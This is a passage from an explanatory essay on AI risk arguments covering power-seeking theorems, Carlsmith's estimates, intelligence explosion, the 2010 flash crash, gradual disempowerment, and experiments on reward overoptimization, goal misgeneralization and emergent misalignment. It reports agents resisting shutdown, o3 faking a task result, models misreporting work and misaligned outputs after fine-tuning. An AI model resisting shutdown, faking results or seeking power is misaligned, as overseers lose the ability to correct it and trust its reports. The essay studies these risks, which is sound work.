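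The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way to an outcome don't matter. The options must have enough symmetry for the label-swapping to work, and irregular randomness in the environment can break that symmetry. Pac-Man fits these conditions well. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one final state, whereas a living player can reach thousands of others. Under most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore keeps the player alive, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real score.

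Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they acknowledge having no formal account of whether, when or why power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. In the small example, nobody is trying to switch the agent off against its interests, and its staying on harms nobody.

### Trained systems are not optimal agents with random goals

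One objection is that the theorem describes agents unlike real systems, which are rarely optimal and whose developers do not choose their goals at random.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The procedure must be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, if the agent in the small example picks the best outcome only 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, it still stays on three times in four on average over all 24 assignments of rewards.

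However, an agent that picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on three times in four, because it stays on in three of them. The figure therefore doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. In practice, the argument depends on whether training gives each outcome a roughly equal chance of becoming the agent's goal.

Developers choose rewards for a purpose, and they can choose ones that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept this, but suggest that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. In the small example, the designer only has to give shutdown the 9. In a realistic setting, an agent that gets more reward from shutdown than from its work has a reason to provoke people into switching it off, and one that gets less has a reason to stop them. A designer would have to make the two rewards exactly equal or find some other kind of goal.

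A trained model may also not pursue its reward at all. Reinforcement learning could leave it with a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, without any single aim. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts power-seeking only to the extent that learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

The reply to this objection is that training does produce some unintended aims, as METR found when o3 faked its result on a kernel task. But an unintended aim doesn't always give a system a reason to seek power. A system that only wants a high score on one kernel gains almost nothing by continuing to run after the task ends. An agent that has to keep a business profitable for ten years would gain much more from money, allies and protection against interference. The objection is therefore strongest for systems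 trained on short tasks, and it weakens as developers train agents for long ones.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence, assuming for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. Gallow found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and keep more choices open later. Gallow found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies the paper did find support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

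Another philosopher, David Thorstad, makes a broader criticism. His 2024 paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. His 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. In the shutdown example, even if survival is useful for most goals, it does not follow that a system would pursue survival so far that humanity permanently loses control.

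This criticism seems right about the theorems. The theorems make it harder to dismiss power-seeking as a human trait projected onto machines, but they do not show that catastrophe is likely. Defenders can reply that they do not need a proof. If there is a substantial chance that capable systems would resist correction, and people deploy many of them, the risk could be large even though some goals never lead to conflict.

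### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith set out those steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and gave each one a probability. His argument does not rely on utility maximisation, so it does not depend on the theorems. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand reasonably well how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Hadshar adds that some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, which would allow them to behave differently in the two.

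Carlsmith's estimates date from 2021. Each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
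| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, and changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. If the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build is 80% instead of 40%, the total is about 10%, and if it is 10%, the total is 1.3%. Small changes in the same direction also compound. Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every one by ten points (with the last stopping at 100%) gives 12.7%.

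In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The original 65% for the first premise now looks low, because AI systems already carry out research tasks that take experts days. Raising it to 95% and keeping the other original inputs gives an overall estimate of 7.5%.

These numbers are judgements, and multiplying them does not make them more reliable. Long chains of estimates are especially prone to error because people easily forget that each estimate has to assume the earlier steps. If safe systems really were much harder to build and companies had strong reasons to deploy unsafe ones, a serious failure would be more likely than it seems today. People can also overestimate the risk of later steps, since a trillion dollars of damage would presumably alarm governments and make them far more careful before anything worse happened. The calculation is most useful for finding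 where two people disagree. It leaves out catastrophes that need no power-seeking, such as those that could come from many systems interacting.

Carlsmith put less emphasis on very rapid growth in AI capabilities than some earlier writers did. The pace of growth still affects the estimate of how likely power-seeking is to disempower humanity, because people have more chances to notice and correct failures when capabilities rise slowly.

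### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers assessed the evidence for a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define such an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

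Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems get better at AI research, which amounts to adding researchers, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software, such as training methods, data and code. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, but new chips need factories that take years to build.

The feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI has partly begun. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Today's systems still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

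Chan and colleagues use computing capacity to estimate how large an AI workforce could become. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

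Many more researchers would not necessarily mean faster and faster progress, because discoveries get harder to make. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though research labour keeps growing.

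Ho and Whitfill estimated values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, once AI has fully automated the research, which has not happened yet, each doubling of *A* would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second would take 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

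The answer is very sensitive to *r*. If λ were 1.11, so that *r* was about 1.1, the same calculation would give about five years instead of 17 months. Software would also have to become billions of times better, and it might well reach physical limits first.

### What could stop the loop

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion assume rapid growth without enough evidence. Thorstad's reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. The history of computer chips supports the first point, since doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

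Chan and colleagues accept that returns diminish, and *r* is meant to measure whether they diminish too fast. This is a good reply in principle, but the measurements are weak. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some gains attributed to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them could raise *r*.

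The 17-month calculation also leaves out bottlenecks other than diminishing returns, such as the computing power researchers need to test ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether they have to, since researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from small ones.

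Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. In mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and learn from automatic checks, and computers can also measure many results in AI research. It is harder to get this kind of feedback in biology, because experiments take time and give noisy results.

Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If AI completed 90% of the work instantly and people still did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole process would be at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks would be hard to automate, and they cite only theoretical work showing that fast enough automation could overcome the problem.

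Training runs also take time, currently three months or more in some cases. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if the time between generations stays fixed, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. A large improvement every three months would still be very fast by historical standards, though, and developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

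Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. Better capabilities let AI take over more research tasks, while better efficiency lets the same computers do more of the tasks AI has already taken over. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Recent progress in capabilities looks fast enough, but progress in efficiency is close to the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Because the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, measuring it better could move the 49% estimate a long way in either direction.

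For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

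A doubling of the pace is a large effect, but it alone does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The second conclusion depends on what would happen if computing power were fixed, but Anthropic's has been growing.

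### What an explosion would mean for control

An intelligence explosion could happen without misaligned systems, but it would make any misalignment harder to correct, because people would have less time between generations of models. As people did less of the research, they might also lose the expertise to spot mistakes. A misaligned system could pass its flaws on to the successors it helped to build. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems as an unsolved problem.

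Loss of control might happen more slowly, or not at all, for several reasons. AI could speed up safety research too. Systems might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they did in most other fields, which would give governments some warning. Even a superhuman system would need time to run physical experiments and set up supply chains before it could produce new technology.

Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion, since systems could also gain power gradually as people handed them more work. But people would then have many opportunities to step in, and defenders of the argument would have to explain why people would miss or decline them. Defenders who rely on an explosion can explain less about human behaviour, but they have to prove more about *r*.

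## The argument from interacting systems and gradual loss of control

People could lose control of AI even if no system sought power. Many systems might each do roughly what their owners wanted and still cause a disaster together. The disaster could be sudden, if failures spread faster than anyone could stop them. It could also take decades, if people handed over so much work and judgement that they kept little influence over their own societies.

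### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces that accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted, and the rest might have melted too if a newcomer had not seen the problem about two hours into the accident.

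Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of systems. A system is *complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. It is *tightly coupled* if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unforeseen way. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they are unavoidable, even if they are very rare.

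More safeguards may not help, since each one adds complexity. The publisher's account of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. It is also hard to decide who should be in charge, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, but often only the people closest to an unexpected fault can understand it.

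The theory has limits that matter for AI. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or the gas leak that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Serious accidents also seldom become catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions, such as a crowd nearby with no warning, were missing. Proponents of a rival school, high reliability theory, have more faith in training and learning from experience. People can also redesign systems to be less tightly coupled, as they did in air traffic control with separation rules and narrow routes.

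### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are on Perrow's list of risky systems, and by 2010 computers did much of the trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, or about 9%, and then quickly regained much of the loss. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

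| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | Buyers have orders waiting for about 100,000 E-Mini contracts |
| 2:30 | Orders have dropped below 50,000 and begin to disappear faster |
| 2:32 | An investment firm's automated program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Buy orders for about 15,000 contracts remain |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%, and buy orders shrink to about 1,000 contracts |
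| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| After 2:45 | Buyers desert many individual shares, some of which trade at a penny or less |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |

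The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote the official explanation. The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought some of its contracts and soon began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If such trading raised the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target would have risen from 4,500 to 9,000, just as real buyers were running out.

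The fall then spread to individual shares. Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's investigation, said in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that many firms had automatic pauses for extreme conditions, and that their staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but it left the market without buyers. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman thought that buying about $25 million of shares at the first of those prices could have halted the fall.

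Researchers and regulators still disagree about how much the high-frequency traders were to blame. Berman concluded that they did not directly cause the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active of them did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This fits Perrow's theory fairly well, because behaviour that was harmless on other days became harmful when combined with a large sale and a shortage of buyers.

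Market manipulation may have contributed to the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. Regulators held him at least partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Even so, his orders probably could not have moved the whole market if other traders' programs had not amplified their effect.

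### Why the market recovered, and why an AI failure might not

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling. The large seller sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so the market could absorb the sale once buyers returned. Traders also had good reason to doubt that Procter & Gamble had lost a third of its value in an afternoon. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares that moved 10% within five minutes. These did not solve the problem completely, and in August 2015 the prices of many investment funds again diverged from the value of their holdings.

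A failure involving AI could be harder to reverse if many organisations relied on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and each hospital's system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have trouble on a typical day, and their neighbours can help. If all the hospitals use one model and a shared update causes the failures, all 1,000 systems fail on the same day. The average number of failures is unchanged, but no hospital has a working system, so none can take the others' patients. A second copy of the model would be a poor check on the doses because it would tend to make the same mistake.

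Buying from different companies might not fully solve this, because their models learn from much of the same text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) discusses "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a fault could spread between models with no direct connection.

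Speed would make matters worse. The E-Mini traded on a single exchange, which could halt trading at once, but if AI agents were working for thousands of companies, there might be no single way to stop them all. Understanding the failure could also take far longer than the failure itself. The SEC needed three months just to assemble and analyse the data on share trading.

Dependence may be the most serious of these problems. Traders could manage without the E-Mini for five seconds, but a country cannot go long without electricity or food deliveries. If AI ran these services and few people still knew how to run them, switching it off could do more harm than leaving it on. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning some skills even before AI can do the work, because training for a job that may soon disappear is a poor investment.

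### Gradual disempowerment

A society that depends on AI in this way may be vulnerable to a sudden shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions add up until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently even without such an event.

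Their argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Citizens influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible influence that matters more, which comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions could neglect people and still thrive, even if every AI system involved followed its instructions.

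The economic part of the argument is the most concrete. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, and then to let AI choose investments and suppliers, since a firm that required human approval would be slower than its rivals. Income would then go mainly to whoever owned the AI systems, or to the systems themselves if they came to control money.

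People might still grow richer for a time, through stocks or government payments, while their share of the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need. For example, if people's incomes doubled but demand from AI companies made land ten times as expensive, people could afford only a fifth as much land as before.

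The political part of the argument draws on the example of *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Many governments expanded schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, the government would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse its orders. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft the laws and explain them.

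On culture, Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of the world's culture, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. This is probably the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires AI systems to be a large audience themselves. A simpler version requires only that companies use AI to find increasingly persuasive content faster than people learn to resist it.

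Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax. A country that limited AI would be at a disadvantage against countries that did not. They propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests, but concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

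There are good reasons to doubt that the loss of control would go so far. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was already one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in societies that still need human workers, soldiers and officials, and there has never been a society that didn't. People could also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

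*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because if millions of people lost their incomes, the unrest or the fall in demand could interrupt the investment that AI progress depends on. The argument for gradual loss of control describes a believable mechanism, but its evidence is mostly historical comparisons, which do not show how likely the mechanism is to run to completion.

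### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer probably the strongest case against both the sudden and the gradual scenario. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. This allows for large effects, since both of those transformed society, but they argue that people and institutions will set the pace at which AI spreads and can keep it under control.

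In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing methods, such as language models; building products, such as AI code editors; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

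Slow adoption also gives people a chance to find faults. A system would have to work reliably in unimportant jobs before anyone gave it an important one, so a tendency to misread instructions should show up while the stakes are low. Engineers could then use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. The five-second pause during the 2010 crash is a fair example, since this crude measure worked before anyone understood what had gone wrong. Drastic restrictions could reduce resilience. For instance, confining advanced AI to a few licensed companies would make everyone dependent on a few models.

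The argument is weaker against faults that appear only when the stakes are high, or only when many systems interact. The high-frequency traders' programs, for example, had worked reliably for years. Pointing out that change is slow also does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument already assumes it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show AI is like earlier technologies. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market up to 2035.

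Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop depending on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI, which would preserve that dependence. However, competition could lead firms to try to save money by cutting supervision. A government can prevent this within its borders by requiring every firm to keep human supervisors, as many governments already require human pilots and doctors, but it cannot impose the same cost on foreign rivals.

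In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They called this strange, because their thesis did not depend on how good one model was. By the same reasoning, the far more capable models of 2026 do not refute the thesis, and the speed of adoption is a better test of it.

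The clearest evidence so far from 2026 is that Anthropic handed over about a quarter of its research and development to lightly supervised AI within five months. This counts against the idea that organisations always need years to change how they work. But Anthropic's staff know the technology unusually well, they need no regulator's approval to use it in their own research, and they can check much of the output automatically. A hospital has none of these advantages, so the figure is weak evidence about the prediction for safety-critical fields.

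Counting users would not measure how many decisions people have handed over to AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice may still make the decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. If those figures stayed low in medicine, finance and government while models kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger.

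## Experiments on how training produces unwanted behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor expect faults in AI systems to show up while the stakes are low. Researchers can also look for faults by training a model under controlled conditions and changing one thing at a time. Such experiments have produced several of the failures that the theoretical arguments predict, such as a score that keeps rising while quality falls and an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The harm was slight, usually a bad answer or a lost game, so these experiments are better evidence about what causes failures than about how severe they could be.

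### Optimising a learned reward too far

The argument from incomplete goals implies that optimising a proxy helps at first and later does damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often improve a chatbot using a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and finding out where the two diverge would take a very large number of human ratings.

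Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (weights), which they called the gold model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family to score highly on a proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

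The simpler of their two methods is best-of-*n*. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. To measure how far this moves the answers from what the model would normally write, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then averages over the answers that selection produces. For best-of-*n* the result is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0 for one answer and about 1.4 for ten. KL behaves like a squared distance, so the formula for the gold score uses its square root, *d*:

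*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

*R* is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. α is the initial rate at which the score rises, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as optimisation goes on. Both depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared.

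With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or about 147 answers per prompt:

| Answers per prompt (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline in this example is slow, and it would take about 24 million answers per prompt to wipe out the gain. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

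Gao and colleagues found the formula by trial and error, without a theory behind it. But they settled on it after seeing results only for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Their other method, reinforcement learning, produced a similar hump with a slightly different formula, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1).

Larger proxies and more training judgements raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 judgements did little better than chance. The common precaution of penalising a model for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't increase the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

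A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a flawed reward more severely. However, both models are tiny by today's standards and could only write text.

The decline in the gold score means that the very highest proxy scores were going to worse answers. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, choosing the answers with the highest proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy scores suggested, so such noise alone cannot explain the decline.

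The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model only imitated human judgement and had the same architecture as the proxies. Real people might differ from a proxy in ways that the gold model did not. The hump does not seem to require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. It is also unclear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied that amount without finding an explicit law.

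### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Gao and colleagues gave their models a flawed reward, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct.

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates many different levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. In training, however, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before.

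Going right had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. An agent that runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed somewhat less often than this, so it had learned something about coins, but not enough to change direction to reach one.

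*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed a formal test to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely incompetent. Let τ be the agent's path through the new environment. The test compares *p*_agt(τ), the probability of that path for an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with *p*_dev(τ), its probability under policies that have no particular goal. If the reward is low but *p*_agt(τ) is larger than *p*_dev(τ) on average, the agent is competently pursuing a different goal. The researchers could calculate these probabilities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun, they had to guess the goal from the agent's behaviour, and ran further experiments to check that the agent was moving right and not looking for a tall wall.

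Even "go right" may be too simple a description of what the agent learned. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic had learned a different proxy from the actor's, one based on location, so it is not clear that the agent had a single goal.

The other experiments varied what the agent could get wrong:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
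|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The last of these experiments is the closest to the argument about power. Keys were useful only for opening chests, and collecting spare ones delayed the reward, but the agent had learned to treat keys as worth having. Gathering them had led to reward in training, when they were scarce, and the agent kept doing it after they became plentiful. It did not work out that keys would help it reach its goal, as Bostrom's argument supposes.

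The unwanted behaviour in CoinRun was easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another solution, an algorithm that kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward information from those levels.

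The maze agent was harder to correct. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region near the top right corner. In both cases, the designers also had to know which feature to vary. That is simple in a game with one coin, but a model trained on ordinary office work might learn thousands of accidental regularities that nobody has thought to remove. With the yellow gem, more of the same training would not have helped, because nothing in it indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

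### When narrow training changes behaviour in general

Language models can generalise in stranger ways than CoinRun's agent, which learned a goal that was slightly too simple. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the new model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

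Betley and colleagues ran several controls. Training on the same number of examples of secure code did not cause the problem, so it was not a general effect of further training. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not cause it either. This control is the most informative because the code was equally flawed, but giving it to the user was an honest answer to a request rather than a betrayal.

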